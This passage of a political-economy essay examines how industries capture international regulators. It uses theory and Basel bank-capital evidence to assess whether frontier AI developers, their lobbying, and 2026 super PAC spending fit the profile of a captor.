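Grossman and Helpman mostly assume that lobbies pay only their own government. In a footnote, they drop this assumption and find that during talks every lobby, wherever it is based, gives only to the government more easily swayed by contributions.

### Rules made out of sight

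The economist Roland Vaubel argued in 1986 that international organisations have a built-in tendency towards collusion among politicians at their citizens' expense. Voters see less of what negotiators do than of what legislatures do, so they punish negotiators less. Vaubel still favoured agreements that remove barriers to trade and capital movements, but feared that collusion would crowd them out.

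In the invented industry, a politician whose voters notice only half of a price rise is in the same position as one with half of the users abroad. In both cases the weight on price is 1/6, and the price rises to 4.8. But in the first case all the losers live at home, so the country as a whole is worse off by 1.9.

Moving a proposal to a distant international committee can weaken opposition only if people would have opposed it at home. A user with $2 at stake would not read a domestic proposal either, so sending it to Geneva changes very little. The move should matter more for questions that would make the domestic news, such as who pays when an AI system causes an accident.

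Voters may also be paying more attention to international organisations than Vaubel thought. Dellmuth and Tallberg write that people around the world are more aware of these organisations, and more engaged with them, than scholars used to believe. They point to protests against the European Union, the World Trade Organization and a proposed trade treaty between Europe and the United States. But these targets are unusually well known, and protests against a meeting on test specifications seem unlikely.

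Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik reach almost the opposite conclusion from Vaubel. In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*, they argue that international institutions can improve democracy at home, partly by restricting the power of special interests. The idea goes back to James Madison, who thought a faction would find it harder to dominate a large republic than a small one because it would face more rival factions. Keohane and colleagues cite trade institutions, which they say favour the broad public over protected industries. They concede that many actual institutions lack these effects.

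Gartzke and Naoi, in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, reply that international organisations are themselves highly political, so there is no reason to expect them to be independent of the interests they are supposed to restrain. *The Political Economy of International Organizations* (2016), a review of mostly empirical research, gives this view some support, finding that the behaviour of these organisations often reflects the interests of politicians and bureaucrats.

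Trade may be a misleading example. Consumers gain from lower tariffs but rarely win them by themselves. Exporters want access to foreign markets, and they are as concentrated as the industries that want protection. The public benefits because its interests happen to match those of a well-organised group. For AI safety, that group might be insurers, or large business customers who would bear the cost of a failure.

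### Every government can refuse

Governments can decline to ratify a treaty, and many international bodies decide by consensus. An industry may therefore have to persuade several governments to get a rule adopted, but may need to persuade only one to block it.

In the earlier example, each of five developers would gain $400 million a year from a favourable rule, and a campaign in one country costs $100 million. Suppose now that ten governments must agree, that all of them would otherwise refuse, and that a different rule would cost each developer $400 million a year.

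| | Win a rule in one country | Win a rule that ten governments must accept | Block a rule that ten governments must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns needed | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Total cost | $100 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| One developer's yearly stake | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Would one pay alone, counting only the first year? | Yes | No | Yes |

The developers are still a privileged group in Olson's sense when they try to block rules, but they have become an intermediate group when they try to win them. Any three could cover the billion dollars and come out ahead, but they would have to agree on how to split it.

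Vaubel's argument can go into the same sum. Let n be the number of governments that the industry has to win over, and let k be the cost of persuading one of them out of public view, as a fraction of what it costs to persuade a government at home. The international rule is cheaper to obtain only if

n × k < 1.

Secrecy would have to cut the cost per government by more than 90 per cent if ten governments were reluctant, but by only a little over half if two were. This difference is the main reason neither Vaubel nor Keohane and colleagues can be right about all international rules.

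Institutions can change how many governments an industry must persuade. Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish delegation, in which states hand work to an international body, from pooling, in which they give up the national veto and decide collectively. Under pooling, an industry that wants a rule has fewer governments to persuade, but an industry that opposes one can no longer rely on a single friendly government to block it.

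Vetoes also limit how strict a rule can be. Suppose three governments would accept mandatory testing before a model's release for at most 90, 60 and 20 days respectively. A majority vote could produce a 60-day rule, but a rule that needs everyone's consent cannot exceed 20 days. The industry can weaken that rule further by lobbying only the most reluctant government. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, describes most international financial rules as the "lowest common denominator" of what regulators, the financial industry and powerful governments will tolerate.

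An agreement that only raises prices is harder to reach. A state with users and no producers loses from any increase above the price it already pays, so it will refuse unless somebody compensates it, though it will accept a price cut. Vetoes should therefore produce many diluted rules and few outright barriers to entry.

One big exception is that a government with no developers of its own may accept a strict licence because it believes the licence will prevent accidents, and the licence then also brings higher prices. Once the licence exists, any government can veto a change to it, so an industry that has come to like the licence needs only one government to refuse.

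A veto also gives a government less bargaining power if the others can go ahead without that government. A small country that stays out of an AI treaty does the treaty little damage, but the home government of the largest developers would do much more by staying out.

### Bargaining abroad and ratifying at home

A government that makes an agreement abroad still has to get it accepted at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each country's legislators, agencies and interest groups ratify or reject it as a whole, since any amendment would reopen the talks. Ratification need not involve a vote. If a government promises austerity to the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has in effect failed.

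Putnam's main concept is the win-set, the set of all agreements that would pass at home. An agreement is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose that country A would ratify any testing rule of at least 30 days, and country B any rule of at most 60. They can agree on anything from 30 to 60. If B's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, and this lowers its limit to 40, the range shrinks to between 30 and 40, and the result moves in B's favour. If lobbying then lowers B's limit to 20, no agreement is possible.

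Opposition at home helps a government bargain, up to a point. During the talks on the Panama Canal, American negotiators kept reminding the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. The same requirement lets 34 of the 100 senators block any treaty, which makes Washington a convenient place for an industry to stop one. Rules that regulators agree among themselves don't go through the Senate, so companies would have to fight them elsewhere.

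Putnam, citing Wilson, expects groups with concentrated gains or losses to have special influence on ratification. He also observes that one multinational company may take part in the domestic bargaining of several countries, as when a mining firm advises both its home government and the government whose minerals it wants.

But negotiations do not always help such groups. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany promised extra public spending worth 1 per cent of its national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam argues that each government contained a minority that already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument, and that foreign pressure and the prospect of something in return let these minorities win. Officials in Washington who want stricter AI rules could use demands from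 abroad in the same way, although Putnam warns that pressure from a country the public sees as an adversary tends to backfire.

Division at home can also make an agreement easier to reach. Putnam imagines a country choosing between deals A and B. Forty-five per cent of voters would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and the remaining 10 per cent would take either rather than nothing. Either deal could pass with 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent would accept only A, B could not pass. By this logic, a divided AI industry leaves its government more room to negotiate than a united one.

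Putnam offers all this as a metaphor that might become a theory, and illustrates it with cases whose outcome he already knew. It is hard to use for prediction because nobody can measure a win-set beforehand. The negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in the other countries. A leader can also refuse a deal that would be ratified at home. Putnam estimates that perhaps 80 per cent of the American public and Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that the main allies would have accepted them too, but Woodrow Wilson refused.

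### Firms outside the agreement

Stigler pointed out that, in a national market, a state cannot raise its sellers' incomes if buyers can go elsewhere. The same applies to groups of states. Suppose that, in the invented industry, a producer outside the agreement can supply any amount at a price of 3, below the political price of 4. Nobody will then pay more than 3, and the protected firms' profit falls from 12 to 7.

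If a producer outside the agreement undercuts the price, the members have two remedies. They can persuade that producer's government to join, or they can require anyone who sells in their market to follow the rule. The second remedy prevents the producer from undercutting the price there, and its reach depends on how many of the customers live in member states, wherever the firms are. A large market such as the European Union can impose this requirement alone.

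Conditional access is harder to enforce for AI than for steel. A user can reach a foreign model over the internet, and anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home. Large businesses are easier to control because they have lawyers and stand to lose more if they break the rules.

A rule that covers many countries normally needs the consent of many governments, so an industry that wants to limit entry has to choose between a rule that competitors can avoid and one that is hard to get. Controls on advanced AI chips may avoid this trade-off, because very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, and these companies are based in a handful of countries. If those governments refused chips to anyone without a licence, they could cover most of the world's large training runs without any other government's consent. This coverage makes chip controls attractive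 for safety, but it is also what would make a licence most effective at protecting established developers.

Firms that can leave also weaken rules unrelated to entry. A government that expects a testing requirement to drive its developers abroad will want a milder one. Developers that already face a strict law at home have a reason to want it applied to their foreign competitors. They may campaign for an international rule after years of opposing the national one, without changing their minds about its merits.

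### States as members of a group

Even a rule that everyone accepts needs inspectors, laboratories and somebody to pay for them. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied Olson's account of groups to states. It treated an alliance's defence as a collective good, because a force that deters an attack on one member largely protects the others too. Like the members of Olson's groups, each state ignores the benefit of its spending to the others.

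Their argument applies equally well to inspecting AI models. In a made-up example, a large country values one more unit of inspection at 12 − Q when there are Q units, a small country values it at half as much, and each unit costs 4. Alone, the large country would buy 8 units and the small one 4. Together, the large country still buys 8 and the small one buys none, because it values a ninth at only about 2. The two would do best with about 9.3 units, and both would choose that number if they split the cost of each unit two to one, in proportion to what they gain.

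Olson and Zeckhauser expected alliances to produce too little defence and large members to pay more than their share. They tested the second prediction on the fourteen NATO members with significant forces in 1964. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national income on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between national income and the share of it spent on defence was 0.49, statistically significant but far from perfect. Portugal, which had the second-lowest national income, spent 7.7 per cent, the second-highest share, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO.

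Portugal illustrates a qualification to the theory, which is that states contribute more when the spending also brings them benefits they don't have to share. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies who distrust each other may therefore end up with larger forces than allies who don't. Governments might likewise pay more for AI testing if the results are useful to their own armed forces.

For AI, the obvious large member is the United States, which has the most to spend and hosts most of the leading developers. If its politicians value those developers' profits, the United States would have the strongest reason to keep inspection light, and it would also have to pay for most of the inspection. Smaller states would gain from stricter inspection but have little incentive to pay for it. International inspectors could then have so little money and staff that they have to rely on the companies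 for expertise.

### Predictions

The published models and arguments support the following predictions, though few have had a serious test.

1. A government acting alone will favour its own producers over foreign users, even if no industry has captured it. This follows from Grossman and Helpman.
2. Talks will cancel much of the influence of rival national industries when their lobbies are about equally strong, and much less when only one side has an industry.
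3. Distance from voters will make capture cheaper, as Vaubel argued, while the need to win over several capitals will make it dearer, which is closer to the view of Keohane and colleagues.
4. Groups with concentrated stakes will have the most influence at ratification, and an agreement will be hardest to reach where a minority can block it. This is Putnam's argument.
5. States will pay for too little joint enforcement, and the largest will carry more than its share, as Olson and Zeckhauser found for defence.

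The next five are inferences from the invented examples and from applying these models to AI.

6. Vetoes will favour dilution over entry barriers. A global licence that raised prices and that states without developers accepted, although they expected no gain in safety from it, would count against this.
7. Capture will be cheapest in technical committees where an industry needs few consents and the public isn't watching, and dearest in treaties that many legislatures must ratify.
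8. Effective entry control will appear mainly where a few governments can cover most of the market, by controlling chips or access to a large body of customers.
9. Developers that face strict rules at home will support extending them abroad, and developers that don't will resist.
10. Enforcement will be weaker than the text of the rules suggests if the government best able to pay for it is also home to the companies it would inspect.

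## Evidence from international bank rules

Bank supervisors have written rules together for half a century, and their record is the best available test of the economic theory of regulation as applied to states. Central bank governors from a group of rich countries created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt Bank in Germany and Franklin National Bank in New York showed that a banking crisis could cross borders. *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The members decide by consensus, and their standards have no legal force in a jurisdiction until it writes them into its own rules.

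Most of the standards concern capital, the money from shareholders and similar sources that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. Capital costs a bank more than borrowing does, so banks prefer to hold less of it. The cost of a stricter rule is therefore concentrated on banks, while the benefit, a smaller chance of a crisis, is spread across the public.

The Committee meets in private, but it publishes a draft of each standard, invites comments for about three months and posts the replies on its website. Researchers can therefore compare the draft, each bank's requests and the final text. More than 100 countries, most of them not members of the Committee, wrote the second Basel accord into law. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) points out that most governments that adopt the standards had no influence over them.

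### Basel I and Japanese competition

After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress pressed American regulators to make banks hold more capital. The banks complained that this put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which held far less. The regulators took the problem to the Basel Committee, which agreed on its first capital accord, Basel I, in 1988. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full, so it required $8 million of capital, while government bonds could require none.

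*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors, 1998) argues that American politicians wanted the accord in order to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. American voters wanted safer banks, but the banks did not want to bear the cost. An accord that also raised costs for the banks' foreign competitors would help politicians satisfy both groups. This is close to Peltzman's balancing of interests, except that some of the cost falls on foreigners, who have no vote.

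The usual theory of international cooperation explains the accord by the gains that governments share. Each government would like safer banks but fears that its own banks will lose business if it acts alone, so all of them benefit from acting together. In December 2025, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, published a speech with a similar argument, that weak and inconsistent standards are in nobody's long-term interest.

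A hypothetical example shows how to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose a common rule is worth $2 billion to each of two countries because it makes crises less likely. If it costs each country's banks $1 billion, both governments gain and should sign willingly. If it costs one country's banks $4 billion, that government loses $2 billion overall and will sign only if refusing would leave it even worse off.

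Oatley and Nabors report that agreement came only after the United States had used its financial power to rule out the status quo. In January 1987 it had announced a joint standard with Britain, which foreign banks might have to meet to do business in New York and London. The need for pressure suggests that Japan expected to lose from the accord, but not that the accord failed to make banks safer, and capital levels rose sharply after it took effect. Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards their capital, so the accord cost them fairly little until the Tokyo stock market fell in 1990.

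American officials still give both reasons for taking part. GAO found that in the negotiations that ended in 2019, the American members wanted to fix weaknesses in the rules and to bring foreign banks' requirements closer to those American banks already faced. A senior supervisor told Congress much the same, according to American Banker's *Regulators highlight benefits of international regulatory accords*. A former regulator quoted in *US has got what it wanted from Basel, say former regulators* more bluntly called the Basel Committee "essentially driven by the US interest".

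### Basel II and the largest banks

By the late 1990s banks had found ways around Basel I. The accord required the same capital for a loan to a very secure company as for a loan to a shaky one, so banks moved towards riskier loans, which paid more. They also sold loans to separate investment vehicles while keeping much of the risk. In 1999 the Committee proposed a new accord to keep at least the existing amount of capital in the banking system, promote fair competition, and cover risks more fully.

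The Basel Committee's 2004 accord, Basel II, let the most sophisticated banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. If a bank's model gave a corporate loan a risk weight of 40 per cent, the bank would need $3.2 million of capital for every $100 million lent, compared with $8 million under Basel I. Smaller banks that could not afford such models had to use standard weights.

Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, argues that large international banks captured the process that produced Basel II, and that the accord missed all three of its aims. Those aims, set out in 1999, do not appear in the final text. In a 2006 study, the Basel Committee forecast that required capital would fall by 7.1 to 26.7 per cent for banks using the advanced models and rise by 1.7 per cent for those using the standard weights. An American regulator had estimated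 in 2003 that capital at the American banks using the most advanced method would fall by 18 to 29 per cent.

Lall builds on the work of Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods, who set out two conditions for global rules to serve the public. On the supply side, the body that writes the rules has to be open and have fair procedures that outsiders can use. On the demand side, there has to be sustained pressure for better rules from well beyond the industry, which usually takes a crisis and someone to lead the campaign. Capture is likely when either condition fails. Lall adds that the order of events matters, because a group that gets involved early can shape what others later argue about.

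The demand side is weak in finance. Pagliari and Young (2012), in *Who Mobilizes?*, sorted the letters that groups sent to financial regulators in several countries and to international bodies, including the Basel Committee. Businesses wrote 87 per cent of them and consumer groups about 1 per cent. But fewer than half of the business letters came from the firms that the rule would regulate, and a quarter came from companies outside finance. These companies did not necessarily oppose the banks, since a manufacturer that wants cheap loans may side with its bank against a stricter capital rule.

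Lall's main evidence of influence is the gap between the Committee's goals and what it did, together with a history of the negotiations. Lobbying may not explain the whole gap. The Committee wanted banks to measure risk better and rewarded those that did with lower requirements. The forecasts also came from years when few borrowers were defaulting, which leads a bank's models to estimate less risk.

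Lall's prediction about the next accord was too pessimistic. The Committee agreed Basel III in 2010, after the financial crisis. The accord raised the minimum for the best kind of capital, mostly shareholders' equity, from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Mattli and Woods's framework can explain this better than a simple theory of capture, because the crisis had created the outside demand that was missing before.

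### What banks asked for and what they got

*Transnational regulatory capture?* (Young, 2012) draws on archives and interviews with people who helped write Basel II. Lobbyists had unprecedented access to the regulators but often failed to change the rules. When they succeeded, the result was sometimes a stricter rule, since a bank may want tighter limits on a business in which its competitors are stronger.

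In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, Young (2010) studied whether individual lobbying campaigns had changed policy, both at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. Conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was enough for success, and the combination that did work was fragile.

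Lall and Young therefore measure different things, and both could be right. Suppose banks make ten requests and the Committee refuses eight, but the two it grants account for 90 per cent of the money at stake. A researcher who counted campaigns would infer that the banks had little influence, while one who studied who gained would infer capture. Permission to use internal models was worth far more than most other things banks wanted. Still, Young's findings are hard to reconcile with the strong claim that banks controlled the Committee.

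In a 2015 article in the Review of International Political Economy, *Asymmetric influence in global banking regulation*, Roman Goldbach scored nine national, transnational and international actors in the Basel II talks, issue by issue. An actor scored 1 on an issue if the accord included something the actor had supported. It scored −1 if the accord left out something it had promoted or included something it had openly rejected. The results for the three most active participants follow.

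| | Proposals adopted | Proposals rejected | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| American regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |

The transnational banks lost more often than they won, but Goldbach found that they still had real influence, through two kinds of alliance operating at once. Governments and firms from the same country worked together to protect their competitive position, while international banks and regulators worked together across borders for common rules. Trivial and vital proposals count equally in the scores, and an actor can score well by asking for what others already wanted. The scores are therefore better evidence that several groups shared influence than of how much each had.

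### The leaked positions

In *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*, Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) studied the positions that national regulators took in the Basel negotiations. The Committee does not publish minutes, so the researchers used leaks reported by the trade publication Risk.net, along with parliamentary documents, testimony and news coverage, to work out where regulators stood on 30 issues, 8 from Basel II and 22 from Basel III. They found 172 positions across the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, plus the European Union for Basel III.

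They used public comments to determine the position of each jurisdiction's largest bank, which they call its national champion. No large bank had favoured any of the proposals, so they compared banks that objected with banks that were neutral or silent.

| Position of the largest home bank | Regulator opposed the proposal | No recorded opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Objected more than its foreign rivals | 28 | 8 |
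| Objected about as much as its foreign rivals | 8 | 75 |
| Did not object | 0 | 53 |

Regulators never opposed a proposal that their largest bank had not objected to. When the bank objected more than its rivals, the regulator took its side in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent when the big banks of all the countries objected equally.

To check that this did not simply reflect a few stubborn regulators or unpopular proposals, Haselmann and colleagues estimated

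Y = δ·S + country effect + issue effect + error,

where Y is the regulator's position and S is the largest home bank's position, on a scale that separates mild from strong objections. The country effect allows for regulators that object to a lot of things, and the issue effect for proposals that nobody likes. The estimate of δ was 0.30, so each step towards stronger opposition by the bank went with a 30 percentage point rise in the probability that its regulator opposed the rule. On the eight issues that affected the countries' largest banks unequally, the figure was 45 points. On the other 22, it was 8 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

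Smaller banks made no difference once Haselmann and colleagues accounted for the largest bank's position, even in countries where small banks had a larger share of the market. They treat this as evidence against the idea that regulators were protecting national financial stability. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the failure of one giant bank can threaten a whole economy even in a country with many small ones.

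They then used software to measure the tone of about 1,500 speeches that regulators gave between 2009 and 2016. *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) reports updated results. The chance that a speech was favourable to regulation fell by about 5 percentage points after the Committee published a proposal that the largest bank in the regulator's country opposed. It fell by 9 or 10 points when the proposal affected the big banks unequally. Regulators' tone on other subjects did not change. In October 2015, for example, Andreas Dombret of the German central bank called output floors, which limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its required capital, "a reasonable approach". Thirteen months later he named avoiding such a floor as one of Germany's two main goals.

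On these unequal issues, the link between a bank's position and a regulator's tone was more than twice as strong for regulators who had worked at a large bank for over five years. This is the study's most direct evidence of capture, though it concerns what regulators said in public, not how they negotiated.

Finally, the researchers compared each of the 30 drafts with its final standard and found that the Committee had diluted 11, under a broad definition that includes long delays. The regression results imply the following counts.

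| | Eight issues that affected the largest banks unequally | 22 other issues |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, or existing rule left alone | 5 | 2 |
| Delayed or relaxed | 3 | 1 |
| Adopted largely as proposed | 0 | 19 |

The contrast is striking, but it rests on only eight issues, and some of the coding is debatable. For example, Haselmann and colleagues count the liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold assets they can sell quickly in a crisis, as almost unchanged. But in January 2013 the Committee widened the list of qualifying assets and delayed the full requirement until 2019.

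### Shared interests or shared information

Haselmann and colleagues write that their analysis "cannot clearly differentiate" between the possible explanations, although they think influence by large banks is the most likely. Something else about an issue could lead a bank and its regulator to the same view. Comparing speeches by the same regulator over time helps with this problem but does not remove it.

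Hoshi (2023), in *Comments on "The Political Economy of Financial Regulation"*, suggests that the bank and the regulator may learn the same facts about a proposal and independently decide that it is bad. The apparent dilution could then be the correction of a mistake. For example, a capital rule designed for American investment banks might do damage in a country whose companies depend on bank loans. Hoshi also argues that the pattern could be a sign that the Committee works well, since requiring consensus protects different kinds of banking system from a rule that suits only one of them.

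Koetter (2021) discussed an earlier version of the study in *Political Economy of Financial Regulation* and pointed out that regulators bargain over a draft before anyone else sees it. The largest banks could have blocked proposals at that stage, and those proposals would not appear in the data, so the study may understate the banks' influence. Koetter also argued that regulators might learn something useful from the consultation.

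The reliance on leaks is another weakness. Haselmann and colleagues counted a regulator as opposing a proposal only if they found evidence that it did. Journalists are more likely to hear about a dispute when a big bank is angry, which would make regulators and banks appear to agree more than they did. The original abstract also refers to "leaked voting records", although according to the paper the Committee does not vote. The abstract on Sarkar's website now has "leaked records" instead. The website lists no journal for the paper, and the 2023 version has the same main results as the 2022 one.

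In 83 of the 119 cases where the largest home bank objected, there is no record that the regulator also objected. So even if lobbying caused every alignment in the data, the banks would not have controlled their regulators.

### What happens after Basel

National regulators can still weaken or reject a rule after the Committee agrees on it. In 2023 American regulators proposed to put the final parts of Basel III into effect, which would have raised required capital by about 9 per cent at banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They abandoned that plan and issued a milder one in March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), the new version alone would raise requirements for the largest banks by 1.6 per cent, but combined with other recent and proposed changes, it would leave them 6 per cent lower.

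A few months earlier, the American members had joined a unanimous statement calling for all countries to adopt Basel III "in full and consistently" (Davies 2025). Other members have mostly done what they agreed. According to the December 2025 BIS speech, the main parts of the final package were in force in over 80 per cent of member jurisdictions.

### Which predictions hold up

The bank evidence fits the prediction that vetoes lead to diluted rules more often than to barriers against newcomers. Basel II did give large banks an advantage over small ones, but mostly by relaxing the rules for large banks. The Basel Committee has always worked by consensus, so there is no way to tell how many of the dropped proposals would have passed under majority voting.

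Two other predictions also fit the evidence well. American banks that faced strict rules at home wanted their foreign competitors to face them too, both in the 1980s and in the latest round. And American practice has fallen well short of the agreed text, as one would expect if enforcement depends on the government of the country where many of the biggest firms are based.

The history of international bank rules counts against the idea that international talks cancel the influence of rival national industries. Whenever the largest banks of different countries had different interests, the Basel Committee diluted or dropped the proposal. Grossman and Helpman's result depends on governments trading concessions, but bank supervisors have much less to trade because they cannot offer a tariff cut in return for a capital rule. AI regulators will have the same difficulty if they negotiate only about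 AI.

The evidence for Vaubel's argument that distance from voters makes capture easier is mixed. The Basel Committee is remote and technical, and large banks did well in Basel II. But in 2026 American banks got more relief from their own regulators than they had obtained in Basel. The most likely reason is the change of president in 2025, which had nothing to do with how far the decision was from voters.

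### How banking differs from AI

The Basel Committee has had five decades to build up staff, procedures and trust between members. It also relies on national supervisors with legal powers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes oversight of frontier AI by contract, describes how a bank supervisor works inside the bank and can take measures ranging from sending a warning letter to withdrawing the bank's licence. These powers do not guarantee that a supervisor will prevent a failure. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest measure, and the bank collapsed in 2023. But most governments have nobody in a comparable position inside an AI company.

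Even experienced supervisors depend on the industry for information. American Banker's *GAO chides OCC for not keeping Basel records 'confidential'* quotes a GAO warning that banks might stop volunteering data if the Basel Committee or its members failed to keep it secret. AI regulators have less experience and fewer legal powers to demand data, so they would probably depend on companies even more.

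Banking also has many more firms than frontier AI, and they want different things. American and British banks with large trading businesses fought the rules on trading, while European banks that relied on their own risk models fought higher capital requirements. Young found that such conflicts strongly affect whether lobbying works. Frontier AI may have fewer of these conflicts because it has only a handful of developers.

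Nearly every important member of the Basel Committee has a large domestic bank to protect, but most governments in AI talks would have no domestic frontier developer to weaken a rule for.

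## Whether frontier developers fit the profile of a captor

Large banks did well in Basel II partly because they had a great deal at stake, governments that wanted them to succeed, and technical knowledge that supervisors needed. Frontier developers look similar at first sight. Together, Olson, Stigler, Peltzman and their critics point to seven features that make an industry likely to capture its regulators.

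- Few members, because small groups can organise without outside help.
- Large stakes, so that at least one member gains more from a rule than the campaign for it costs.
- Shared interests, because lobbying often fails when businesses want different things.
- Stable membership, because companies that expect to deal with each other for years can punish a free rider.
- Control over what regulators know, which lets an industry steer officials who mean well.
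- Entrants who can be kept out, because newcomers would otherwise compete away whatever the rule had won.
- Unorganised opponents, who pay for the rule without resisting it.

An industry can capture its regulator even if it lacks some of these traits. Truckers and barbers, for example, were numerous but still got American governments to limit entry to their trades. An industry that lacked most of the traits would be unlikely to succeed.

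### Few firms with a lot to gain

TMTPost's list of four American leaders and Parekh's list of two are both well under the limit of twenty equal firms in the hypothetical lobbying campaign.

The real stakes are larger than in that example. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November. If a rule let OpenAI charge 0.5 per cent more without losing customers, it would gain $250 million a year. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. OpenAI could have given that whole sum itself and recovered it from the rule's gains within a year.

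It is less clear what the companies have to protect. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter* (2026). A company whose losses exceed its revenue is hardly collecting a rent. Its investors are paying for profits they expect later. The company therefore has a strong reason to care about rules, but it has to guess which ones will matter when the profits arrive.

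### What they spend in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the Washington watchdog group POGO. This was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

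Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than the AI labs do. Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Google spent $3.57 million in the second quarter, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. The older companies also lobby to protect their other businesses. Meta's lobbyists worked on issues such as child safety and privacy, so its total is a poor measure of how hard it lobbies on AI.

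The lobbying figures for the newer companies do not quite agree. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. But POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million that quarter, which would leave nearly $3 million for Nvidia and put it well ahead of Anthropic. Perhaps only one of the counts includes payments to outside lobbying firms. Both sources show spending rising steeply.

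These are still tiny sums for such companies. OpenAI spent about $1 on lobbying in the second quarter for every $8,300 of revenue it took in during the third. Either influence is very cheap or the company doesn't think more lobbying would gain it much. The rise in spending is also consistent with fear of regulation. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms, and a company facing that many bills would hire lobbyists even if it had no hope of winning a favourable rule.

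### Election money on both sides

The developers and their backers have also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They have spent much of this money against each other.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two super PAC networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

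The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he finished second.

By Gage's count in *The AI Factions* (2026), groups that favour light rules spent $27.9 million in the whole campaign, while safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million. Some of the $44.4 million came from a frontier developer. These figures contradict the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (quoted by POGO).

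Companies that disagree about most rules might still unite behind a few, such as a barrier against newcomers, which would help both OpenAI and Anthropic. But Andreessen and Horowitz make their living by investing in newcomers, and Gage lists the belief that regulation entrenches established companies among the views of their camp. So the best-funded network on the industry's side depends on donors who have good reason to oppose barriers against newcomers, which Stigler thought every powerful industry would seek.

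Frontier developers are badly divided compared with Olson's steelmakers, who all wanted the same tariff. Some of the division may be strategic. A developer can support a strict rule because it would hurt a competitor more.

### What the election money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). They got little visible return. Two groups tied to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." In October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

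White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the day after the vote. That result mostly reflects cryptocurrency money, which made up about $170 million of the $250 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis that found only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

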